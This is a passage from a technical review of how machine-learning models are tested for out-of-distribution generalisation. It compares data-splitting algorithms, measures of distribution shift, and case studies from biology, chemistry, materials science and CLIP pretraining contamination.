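When templates are held out, the combinations of rules behind the test queries are almost as familiar as in a random split, even though the model has to write queries of a form that it has never produced.

Keysers and colleagues found that three standard network designs failed on the MCD splits, and that accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. The follow-up study *-CFQ* (2020) found the same for designs made specifically to combine familiar parts.

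Ordinary datasets do not include the rules that generated them, so *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method by taking atoms and compounds from the correct output. If the output is a database query, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The algorithm starts with an initial split and then swaps pairs of examples between training and testing. It accepts a swap if compound divergence rises and the constraint on atoms still holds, and stops when no such swap remains.

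A simple split can be harder than a more refined one. Godbole and Jia tried several splits of Spider, and T5-base scored 66.2% on the one with new compounds, 60.1% on the one with new query templates and 50.0% on the one that held out the longest questions. The compound split has the advantage of narrowing down the cause of an error, because unfamiliar atoms cannot be responsible.

### Graded series of splits

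A single split measures performance at one distance from the training data. With several splits at increasing distances, researchers can plot performance against distance and see where it starts to fall.

Madan and colleagues built a short series of this kind for their macaque data. They picked one image at random and ranked the others by their distance from it in embedding space. They used the nearest 80% for training and the ID test, discarded the next 10% to leave a gap, and used the following 5% as a near OOD test and the last 5% as a far one. The models predicted best on the ID test, worse on the near OOD test and worst on the far one. Across all recording sessions, the rank correlation between performance and distance to the closest training image was −0.49, so distance explained much of the variation but far from all of it.

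SPECTRA, a framework for biological data, produces a longer series. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, describe how it works:

1. Choose a property that should affect how well a model generalises, such as sequence similarity, and compare every pair of examples on it.
2. Link all similar pairs in a graph.
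3. Use the graph to make a series of splits with less and less overlap, where overlap is the share of test examples that are similar to some training example. A parameter controls this and runs from 0 (most overlap) to 1 (least).
4. Train and test the model on each split, plot its performance against the parameter, and compute the area under the curve.

*Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) applies SPECTRA to patient records and defines overlap as the share of training examples that are similar to at least one test example. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

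Each existing benchmark is a single point on such a curve, often near the easy end. Ektefaie and colleagues found that in a well-known benchmark that holds out whole protein families, 97% of the test proteins were still similar to some training protein. In a version that holds out larger superfamilies, the overlap was 71% and two networks were half as accurate. Another dataset, of molecules that bind to proteins, had an overlap of 76% when split by date.

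The area under the performance curve is convenient for ranking models, but it can hide a sharp drop in performance when training and test data overlap little. A simple logistic regression for predicting whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin had an area of 0.86. Its AUC was above 0.9 at high overlap but 0.5, no better than guessing, at the lowest overlap, where three neural networks stayed above 0.7. For a developer who expects new strains, performance at the lowest overlap is more informative than the area.

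Results can also differ between splits with the same overlap. At the strict end of the rifampicin curve, one network's AUC had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across splits. Most resistance comes from mutations in one short stretch of a gene, and some splits put different parts of that stretch in training and testing. The network did worse the more the two parts differed, and the chosen similarity measure did not capture this difference.

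SPECTRA still has two practical problems. It reduces overlap by removing similar examples, which can shrink the training set, so part of a curve's decline may come from having less training data. Producing a curve also requires training the model once per split, which took five days for the largest model and one hour for logistic regression.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) had more control because they generated every example themselves. They listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs and trained small networks to write a program from 1,000 input-output pairs. They described each program by its structure (how its operations are nested) and its behaviour (the shape of the curve it computes).

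Their density splits cover the same range of programs but sample it differently. To cover the range of structures evenly, they chose programs with a probability proportional to the average distance to their five nearest neighbours, so that programs in sparse regions came up more often. They did the same for behaviours, and made a third, diverse sample that varies both. The table gives the share of test problems that each network solved at the first attempt:

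| Training sample | Tested on diverse | Tested on varied behaviour | Tested on varied structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Varied behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Varied structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Training on varied behaviour gives the best results by a wide margin when each network is tested only on its own kind of data, but the worst results on the other two kinds.

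For their support splits, Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the centre of the full set of programs, enclosing 80% of them. They trained networks on programs inside the boundary and tested them on unseen programs from both sides. When distance was measured by behaviour, the networks solved 13.1% of problems both inside and outside. When it was measured by structure, they solved 18.8% inside and 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. Larger networks solved more problems, but the gap remained. Part of the gap may exist because the outer programs are harder to write, which can't be checked because no network was trained on them.

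### Thirty-one algorithms compared

Most splitting algorithms were first written for one paper and one kind of data, so they were hard to compare. Larson and Shah's library, released in November 2026, provides 31 of them through one interface. Each takes a list of embeddings and returns a training set and a test set. Fourteen make the two sets dissimilar, eight make them as similar as possible, six match their distributions, one splits at random, and two keep groups or near-duplicates together.

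The choice of split can greatly affect a classifier's score. In one toy dataset, the points form two interlocking crescents, the "two moons", and the task is to tell which crescent a point belongs to. The same classifier scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial splits.

Larson and Shah then split five text datasets, kept 70% of each for training and fitted a simple linear classifier to the embeddings. The tasks were to sort questions by type (TREC), film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), news by topic (AG News), requests to an assistant by intent (CLINC-150) and encyclopedia entries by category (DBpedia). The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) the classifier lost compared with a random split.

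| Test examples | TREC | SST-2 | AG News | CLINC-150 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the average example | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Least connected to the rest in a graph of similar examples | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| In sparse regions | 20.3 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Chosen to maximise MMD | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
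| With an unusual label for their cluster, plus neighbours | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Control: random, same share of each class | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Control: every cluster divided between both sides | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The largest drop was 36.1 points. The controls changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points, so the drops come from how the algorithms choose test examples, not from resplitting itself. A dissimilar test set is not always harder, since the graph method produced a drop of 0.0 points on SST-2.

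Three different algorithms each produced the hardest split on at least one of these datasets, but the rankings of the adversarial algorithms were similar overall. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, was 0.75. The difficulty of a method's splits can still depend on the task. The graph method's splits were among the hardest for classification, but they lowered the score by only 1.0 point when the task was to find names in sentences, while testing on the examples farthest from the average lowered it by 14.1. Maximising MMD had little effect on text but lowered accuracy by 12 to 21 points on three sound datasets.

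The method based on unusual labels groups the examples into clusters and finds the most common label in each. It puts examples with that label in the training set and starts the test set with the others. Suppose most product reviews that mention a refund are negative. The few positive ones then go into the test set, and a model that learned to treat "refund" as a sign of a negative review gets them wrong. This is a correlation shift, while the distance and density methods mainly produce a diversity shift. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters from 5 to 200 on 12 datasets, the drop it produced changed by a median of 15.9 points.

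Because of this sensitivity, it is easy to pick a split that makes a model look good or bad. Larson and Shah recommend using more than one algorithm, always reporting the result for a random split as well, and stating all settings.

### Searching for the region where a model fails

The algorithms above choose test data before any model has trained on the split. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (November 2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues instead use a model's failures to guide the choice. They wanted to compare two kinds of model on tables of numbers. CoGA2M, their own, adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. LightGBM, which is widely used, combines many decision trees.

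For each dataset, they searched for a compact region in the interior of the data whose examples are hard to predict from the rest:

1. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES proposes 20 regions.
2. The examples inside a region become the test set. A simple model, the learner, trains on the examples outside it, with 10% of them set aside for validation.
3. CMA-ES shifts its next proposals towards the regions where the learner did worst.
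4. Whenever the learner's score reaches a new low, the program saves the split. It stops after 20 saved splits or 300 rounds, and the whole search runs five times.

The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. It has no lower limit. Dimitriadis and colleagues ran the search with two learners: k-nearest neighbours, which averages the values of the most similar training examples, and support vector regression, which fits a smooth function. They counted a search as successful only if it pushed the learner's R² below 0. This gave splits for 40 of 48 datasets, 28 made with nearest neighbours and 12 with support vector regression. From each series they kept the splits in the lowest third of the range of scores.

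They then tested CoGA2M and LightGBM on all 40 datasets and excluded those that could not show a useful difference:

- 12 on which both models had an OOD R² below 0
- 6 on which both had an ID R² below 0.5, including three of the 12
- 3 on which both had an OOD R² above 0.9, so that the search had probably failed to make a hard test

These counts come from the paper's table of results. The counts in its text differ slightly and do not add up to the 22 datasets that remained.

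For each of the 22 datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues computed how much each model's R² changed from the ID to the OOD test, then subtracted LightGBM's change from CoGA2M's. A positive difference means that R² fell less for CoGA2M. The mean difference was 0.247, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. The one-sided p-value was 0.006 when they resampled the datasets and 0.023 in a t-test. R² fell less for CoGA2M on 18 of the 22 datasets.

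The median advantage is 0.12, which is smaller than the mean, and two datasets account for over 60% of the total. One of them, on laptop prices, should have been excluded under the first rule because both models scored below 0 on its OOD test (−0.012 and −2.356). Without it, the mean falls to 0.158 and the p-value of the t-test rises to about 0.03. The direction of the result therefore stays the same, but its size is uncertain.

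On 12 of the 40 datasets, both models kept an OOD R² above 0.5 even in the hardest regions the search found.

### Whether such splits favour some models

If one model's failures define the test set, that model will do badly on it by design, and similar models may too. This gives models that work differently an unfair advantage. Adversarial filtering, a related method that removes examples that are easy for a particular model, is known to have this problem.

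Dimitriadis and colleagues guarded against this by using two learners that were not among the models being compared. When both learners produced usable splits, the team normally chose the ones made with nearest neighbours, which they expected to bias the comparison least.

That expectation may not hold, because nearest neighbours and decision trees both predict by averaging the values of training examples, while CoGA2M, like support vector regression, fits a smooth function across a gap. Regions where nearest neighbours predicts poorly might therefore also be hard for LightGBM. The results give this some support, since CoGA2M's mean advantage was 0.31 on the 16 datasets split with nearest neighbours and 0.07 on the 6 split with support vector regression. But six datasets are few, one of them pulls the average down strongly, and CoGA2M still lost less on five of the six. The medians, 0.12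 and 0.08, are much closer. A better check would be to split every dataset with both learners and see whether the same model does better both times.

Godbole and Jia tested the objection more directly for likelihood splits by training GPT-2 on the Spider task. It scored 9.3 points lower than T5-base on random splits and 8.8 to 11.4 points lower on the four kinds of split that GPT-2 had been used to create, so those splits put it at little or no extra disadvantage. This is probably because GPT-2 had been used only to measure how unusual the questions were, not to predict which ones it would answer wrongly.

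Splits based on embeddings do not depend on any model's errors, but they do depend on the network that computed the embeddings. As Larson and Shah point out, a different network can embed the same examples differently and produce a different split.

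## Checking that the subsets really differ

Two hospitals may use the same scanner and treat similar patients, and two clusters of embeddings may lie side by side. A split between them is then hardly different from a random split, so a small generalisation gap is no evidence of robustness. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the training and test subsets differ, which they usually do using embeddings or other computed features. Computing the same measure for two random halves of the training data gives a useful baseline, because few measures are exactly zero on finite samples, even when both samples come from the same distribution.

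### Four measures of difference

The Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of earth into another, has a simple form when both sets contain n examples. Pair each training example with a different test example, and choose the pairing with the smallest total distance:

Wasserstein distance = (1/n) Σ distance between the two members of a pair, summed over all pairs

Suppose three training texts have 4, 6 and 8 words and three test texts have 6, 8 and 16. One pairing with the smallest total difference has differences of 2, 2 and 8 words, so the distance is their average, 4. The measure reflects how far apart the examples are as well as whether they differ. But the unusually long 16-word text accounts for two thirds of the total in this pairing, and a distance of 4 is hard to interpret without another split to compare it with.

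Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. Its similarity function k, also called a kernel, in effect turns each example into a long list of features φ(x). As *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) sets out, MMD is the distance between the average features of the two sets:

MMD = ‖average φ(train) − average φ(test)‖

The kernel determines which differences affect MMD. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how close two examples must be to count as similar. If σ is far too large, every pair has a similarity of about 1, and if it is far too small, every pair of different examples has a similarity of about 0. In both cases MMD is close to 0 even when the sets differ. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a common rule, which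 sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of examples. In simulations in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), a Gaussian kernel detected differences more often than three alternatives. MMD also becomes less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows, which is a drawback for embeddings with hundreds of them.

A classifier can also serve as a measure of difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives the procedure:

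1. Take equal numbers of examples from both subsets and label each one with the subset it comes from.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the others to predict the subset.
4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.

If the subsets have the same distribution, the accuracy should be near 50%. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), chance alone produces a standard deviation of √(1/4n) for n held-out examples. With 400 examples this is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% is very unlikely to be luck. The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach depends only on the two distributions, p and q:

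Best accuracy = ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)), summed over all inputs x

Suppose 30% of the new shop's fruit pictures show a wooden crate, none of the old shops' pictures do, and nothing else differs. If both groups count equally, a classifier that predicts which group a picture came from can reach an accuracy of at most ½ × (0.3 + 1) = 65%.

The result is a percentage of correct answers, which makes it easy to interpret, as the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) points out. The test also doesn't require choosing a kernel by hand. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that the test is equivalent to an MMD test whose kernel comes from the trained classifier. But the test needs enough data for both training and testing, and accuracy is a coarse statistic that can miss small differences. Accuracy also can't distinguish between large differences.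 A classifier can separate photos of cats from photos of tigers almost perfectly, so it would score about the same on cats and lorries, even though they differ more. Near-copies can raise accuracy as well. If five pictures of one dog belong to the same subset and four are used for training, the classifier can easily place the fifth.

The distance from a test example x to the nearest training example t differs from the other three measures in giving each test example its own score:

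d(x) = min ‖x − t‖, over all training examples t

Researchers can therefore see whether all the test examples are moderately unfamiliar or a few are very unfamiliar, and they can plot accuracy against distance. However, a single stray training example can make a whole region look covered, and the measure ignores the labels.

The distance also depends heavily on how researchers describe the examples. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) described drug-like molecules in four ways, including by the groups of atoms they contain and by their physical and chemical properties. They ranked the test molecules by novelty under each description. Correlations between the rankings went from −0.09 to 0.84 and averaged 0.32. A molecule can therefore be close to the training data under one description and far from it under another.

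### Estimating diversity shift and correlation shift

None of these measures uses the labels in its basic form, so they can miss a change in how a feature relates to the label. Ye and colleagues extended the classifier test to estimate diversity shift and correlation shift separately:

1. Train a network to decide whether an example comes from the training or the test side. The network condenses each picture into eight numbers, then decides on the basis of these numbers and the example's label. Sample both sides and all labels equally often, which removes label shift.
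2. Keep the eight numbers as features. Estimate how densely each side fills the feature space by placing a smooth bump on every example and adding up the bumps.
3. Draw 10,000 points from this space. Where either side has a density of practically zero, count the difference in density towards diversity shift.
4. Where both sides have a substantial density, compare how often each label occurs there and count the difference towards correlation shift.

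The label in step 1 is essential. If red nets are equally common in the old and new shops, a red net alone does not show where a picture was taken. But a picture of a red net with the label "lemon" probably came from a new shop, because the old shops mostly sold lemons in yellow nets.

Ye and colleagues checked the method on Colored MNIST, whose digits are red or green. They kept the setting that controls the link between colour and label at 0.1 in training and varied it in testing.

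| Test data | Wasserstein | MMD | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link reversed (0.9) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Link partly reversed (0.7) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Link unchanged (0.1) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Link unchanged, but digits turned blue | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The Wasserstein distance and MMD barely change when the link between digit and colour reverses, because both subsets still contain the same digits and colours, and only the pairing has changed. Turning the digits blue raises MMD to 1.00, but MMD alone would not show which kind of shift caused the increase.

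They then applied the method to existing datasets, including several test sets for models trained on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in various surroundings) | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, paintings and other renditions) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
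| ImageNet-V2 (new photos chosen to resemble the old ones) | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The estimates indicate which kind of shift dominates more reliably than they measure its size. For the hospital dataset Camelyon17, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07, with an error of 0.80, although diversity shift cannot exceed 1 by definition. For PACS, one larger network gave values between 0.58 and 2.68, depending on the data split and the style held out, but every network estimated almost no correlation shift. The low diversity shift for ImageNet-R is surprising, since drawings and paintings are rare in ImageNet.

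Knowing the dominant shift can help in choosing a training method. In 2021, Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 methods designed for OOD data. Three methods ranked above ERM on datasets dominated by diversity shift, and two did on datasets dominated by correlation shift, but none did on both. Researchers still use the distinction in 2026. *Rethinking GA2Ms* adds that correlation shift can come from a hidden variable that affects both the feature and the label. In the fruit example, that variable could be a wholesaler that deals mainly in oranges and packs everything in red nets.

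### Dissimilar subsets are not always harder

The graph split of the SST-2 film reviews did not lower accuracy, even though a classifier trained to separate the two sides could do so almost perfectly (AUC 0.995). Larson and Shah explain that the sides differed in length, with an average of 7.2 words in the training sentences and 15.3 in the test sentences, and that the sentiment classifier did about equally well on short and long sentences. They therefore recommend reporting the dissimilarity of a split together with the model's accuracy on each side.

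Accuracy can also be low when MMD is small. Reversing the colours in Colored MNIST barely changes MMD, but in 2021 a model trained in the ordinary way scored only 29.9% on the reversed colours, where guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. The model scored so low because it had learned to use colour, which now pointed to the wrong label.

Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift does not indicate how difficult it is for a model. A shift lowers accuracy if it affects something the model relies on, and comparing the data alone cannot show whether it does.

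### Leaving out chemical elements

The largest demonstration of this problem comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a material's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. They used three databases of computed values, with about 76,000, 146,000 and 1 million entries.

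They left out all materials in each database that contained a certain element, or any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table. They also left out materials by crystal symmetry, at three levels of detail. Each left-out set needed at least 200 materials, and this produced over 700 leave-one-subset-out tasks. The models included random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees; ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds; and a language model that takes a text description of the crystal as input.

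Most tasks were easy. In the database of 146,000 materials, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and boosted trees did for 68%. Their ID scores on a random split were 0.996 and 0.979. The tasks that left out a crystal symmetry were even easier. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for all of the most detailed symmetry groups and above 0.98 for 88% of them. When Li and colleagues removed the whole fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table, ALIGNN still scored between 0.95 and 0.97.

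The models could do this because most of them represent an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. A model trained without magnesium can still learn from similar elements such as calcium. This doesn't require a large dataset. On about 1,200 materials made only from the six metals between chromium and copper, boosted trees scored 0.87 to 0.93 on the left-out metal and 0.93 on a random split. The language model was the worst in most of the element tasks despite a good ID score. A likely reason is that it receives each element as a separate symbol, with no built-in information about which elements are alike.

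Similar crystals can also have different symmetry labels. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly along one axis changes its symmetry group but hardly changes its structure, so a training set that excludes all cubic crystals still contains very similar ones.

The failures were concentrated in hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. R² was below 0 for hydrogen and fluorine, which is worse than always predicting the average. All the models overestimated the energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds. ALIGNN's predictions still had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true values for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, so they could help rank candidate materials even though the values were wrong. The amount of training data did not explain the failures. When Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first one's errors, the corrections for these three elements depended mainly on chemical composition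 rather than crystal structure. The chemistry of the other elements was apparently a poor guide to the chemistry of these three.

To find out why some tasks were easy, Li and colleagues looked at where the left-out materials lay among the training materials. They took each model's embeddings or input features, reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP, and estimated the density of training data around each left-out material. They counted a material as outside the training region if this density was very low.

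| Left out of training | Share inside the training region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Materials with magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² for the 24% outside |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% | Error lower than on the ID test |
| Materials with any element from the fifth row | 93% | Good overall |
| Materials with oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Materials with hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |

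The table suggests that the test on materials with five or more elements measures interpolation. This would explain success on the test more simply than earlier researchers' claim that the ability emerges in large models.

The two groups of tasks also responded differently to more training. Errors on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen, ALIGNN's error rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to 1 million materials, even though its ID error kept falling. For fluorine, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made poor predictions worse. The error of boosted trees on fluorine fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose. An easy OOD test can therefore suggest that more data improves generalization broadly, when it helps only inside the region the training data already covers.

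Density explains the average error better than it explains errors on single materials, some of which were large even in dense regions. The threshold for "outside" is also a choice, and projecting to two dimensions loses information. ALIGNN's embeddings come from the same network whose errors they are meant to explain. The result for the fifth row avoids this problem because Li and colleagues obtained it from the fixed input features of the boosted trees.

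### Different scaffolds, similar molecules

Drug researchers have found the same weakness in a popular kind of split that holds out whole scaffolds. A molecule's scaffold is its framework of rings and the links between them. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025) point out in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* that two scaffolds can differ by a single atom, or one can be part of the other. The molecules built on them may then be nearly identical.

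Guo and colleagues split 33,118 molecules in four ways and trained 8,400 models to predict how well the molecules stop the growth of 60 kinds of cancer cell. Random splits were the easiest, and scaffold splits were only slightly harder. Splits into small clusters of similar molecules were harder still, and splits into seven large clusters were the hardest. They made the large clusters with UMAP, which loses some information about the molecules. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports this objection, as well as the objection that clusters of very unequal size may make the scores more variable.

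A scaffold split can also be too easy. *KinDEL* (2024), a dataset of molecules tested for binding to two proteins of a kind important in cancer, rejected one for this reason. It contains about 300,000 different scaffolds, many of which belong to only one molecule, and the most common is a plain benzene ring.

How much a scaffold split lowers scores also depends on which property the model predicts. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), the scaffold split raised the error by 38% and 83% on two small datasets, but by only 4% for lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water). Small groups of atoms that occur in many scaffolds largely determine lipophilicity.

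Zheng and colleagues measured what scaffold splits can miss by holding out the scaffold groups that were most isolated and had the most unusual physical and chemical properties. Across six tasks, the error was a median of 87% higher than with an ordinary scaffold split of the same size.

The most extreme result was for predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), the average AUC was 0.972 on random splits and 0.959 over 200 scaffold splits, which suggests a robust model. A different model, tested by Zheng and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.879 on the ordinary scaffold split and 0.409 on the isolated scaffolds, which is worse than guessing. Isolated molecules were less likely to enter the brain, but the model gave them higher scores. A graph network's AUC also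 dropped on the isolated scaffolds, but only to 0.659, so only the weaker model did worse than guessing.

No split was the hardest on every task. An established method for limiting similarity between training and test data made one task harder than the isolated scaffolds did. It made another task slightly easier than the ordinary scaffold split did.

### Attributes of unrelated objects

Researchers can check a split by measuring whether a suspected shortcut still works on it. In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) did this for attributes such as "has four legs", which applies to both dogs and chairs. A classifier that learns this attribute from dogs and cats may only have learned to recognise mammals, but it will still do well if the test objects include horses.

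They tested 211 attributes of the 1,854 kinds of object in their dataset. They embedded each object with four pretrained image models and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings for each attribute. The score is the classifier's F1 minus the F1 expected from guessing. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found. To measure the shortcut, they correlated the scores with how concentrated each attribute is in one broad category, such as mammals or containers. A correlation near 0 suggests that the classifiers do not depend on the category.

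| How objects were kept on the same side | Score with SigLIP | Score with Swin-V2 | Correlation with category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (random split) | 45.0 | 43.2 | 0.37 |
| Similar pairs named by ChatGPT-4o | 43.7 | 42.0 | 0.36 |
| Objects with very similar embeddings | 42.8 | 39.2 | 0.36 |
| Whole clusters of embeddings | 39.9 | 34.3 | 0.12 |
| Whole broad categories | 32.1 | 25.1 | 0.06 |

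The chatbot's pairs were sensible, such as cup and mug, but they covered only 12% of the objects, so most related objects could still end up on opposite sides of the split. The correlation hardly changed. Clustering covered every object and removed most of the shortcut without using category labels.

The low scores in the last row reflect both the loss of the shortcut and a shortage of positive examples. Some attributes occur almost entirely within one category, so it is hard to keep enough positive examples on both sides of the split when a whole category has to stay together.

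### Subsets the model saw in pretraining

So far, the comparison has been between the test data and the data used to train the model for the task. But developers pretrain many models on a much larger, general dataset before fine-tuning them on the task. Even if they fine-tune such a model only on photos and test it on sketches, its pretraining data may have included sketches.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The pretraining data can contain copies of the test pictures (sample contamination) or other pictures of the same kind, such as different sketches (domain contamination). Removing copies does not solve domain contamination. An earlier study removed every image very similar to those in several standard test sets from a large pretraining collection, but about 11 million drawings, paintings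 and other renditions remained.

The question matters for CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. It can classify a picture without further training by choosing the label whose text embedding is closest to the picture's embedding. CLIP does well on sketches and paintings, which researchers often took as evidence of OOD generalisation.

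Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by controlling what the model saw:

1. They labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and 12,000 from standard test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural pictures have realistic fine textures, while renditions have flat or simplified ones.
2. They trained classifiers on part of the LAION labels and set them to accept a picture only at a level of confidence where 98% of decisions were correct.
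3. They applied the classifiers to 200 million LAION pictures from which near-copies had already been removed. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They left out the many uncertain cases.
4. They used the same classifiers to remove misplaced pictures from the test sets.
5. They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size, and compared the accuracies.

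| Training data (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural pictures. The second row is the best comparison because it differs from the first only in the replaced pictures. On most rendition test sets, the natural-only model's accuracy was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random sample, and this ratio was stable for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. CLIP's performance on renditions therefore came largely from training on them. Some of what the model learned from natural pictures still transferred to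 renditions, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on tasks with hundreds of classes.

The cleaning in step 4 also showed that subset names can be misleading. In several test sets, including ImageNet-R and the painting and clip-art subsets of DomainNet, at least 5% of the pictures belonged to the opposite kind. The natural-only model scored 22.0% on renditions before cleaning and 17.8% after.

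The experiment covers one type of model and one pair of domains. Extending it to other domains requires a classifier that reliably recognises the domain, which is harder to build for hospitals or dialects than for sketches. Training from scratch on tens of millions of pictures also takes a lot of compute.

### Dividing test data by what the model already knows

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, took a cheaper approach. Instead of changing the pretraining data, they divided the test pictures according to how well a pretrained CLIP model already connected each one with its correct label. They call this the alignment score:

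Alignment score = cosine similarity between the embedding of the picture and that of a text such as "a photo of a dog"

Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Teterwak and colleagues computed this score before fine-tuning. They discarded pictures that scored below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the label often appeared as text in the picture. Of the remaining pictures, they called those that scored at least 0.21 well aligned and the rest poorly aligned.

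They then ran leave-one-subset-out tests on five DomainBed collections. For comparison, they trained another model on data from all the subsets, including the one used for testing. CLIPood, which tries to preserve what a model learned in pretraining, was the best single fine-tuning method overall.

| Average accuracy | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
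| Trained on the test subset as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood was 27.6 points less accurate on the poorly aligned pictures than on the well-aligned ones. But the model trained on the test subset also lost 15.2 points, so some of those pictures are simply harder or have doubtful labels. A better measure is the gap between CLIPood and that model, which grew from 6.3 to 18.7 points. On well-aligned pictures from Office-Home and PACS, the best methods did better than the model trained on the test subset. On the wildlife pictures of Terra Incognita they did far worse than that model, which scored 93.4% against CLIPood's 63.5%.

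Teterwak and colleagues also searched a public LAION collection of 400 million pictures for the one most similar to each test picture. The similarity between the two pictures predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much less well than alignment did. A similar picture in the pretraining data apparently helps only if the model learned to connect it with the right label.

The alignment score does not show whether a subset was in the pretraining data, because a model may handle a new kind of picture well or a familiar kind badly. The threshold of 0.21 is also partly circular, since Teterwak and colleagues set it where a fine-tuned model's accuracy began to rise. They published the scores so that others can try different thresholds.

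### Secret pretraining data

Many developers do not disclose their pretraining data, so researchers cannot search it for a subset or remove that subset. They can still compute the alignment score if the model provides embeddings of both pictures and texts. For other models, they can run the held-out test before fine-tuning. If a model already classifies 90% of sketches correctly, a score of 91% after fine-tuning on photos provides almost no information about transfer from photos to sketches.

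Searching a public web collection can show that a subset was easy to find online, but a failed search does not show that the subset was absent from the model's undisclosed training data. Test pictures made after the model's training ended rule out copies but not domain contamination, because a new sketch still resembles millions of older ones. To rule out domain contamination, researchers need either a kind of data that was rare or private before the model was trained, such as images from a new type of scanner, or a smaller model whose pretraining data they control. The smaller model can show whether a training method transfers to a new domain, but not what was in the original model's training data.

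## Rotating the subset used for training

Researchers can rotate the subsets through the training role in several ways, which differ in cost and in the question they answer.

### Schemes and their costs

Leave-one-subset-out trains on as many subsets as possible:

1. Set aside some examples from every subset for ID tests.
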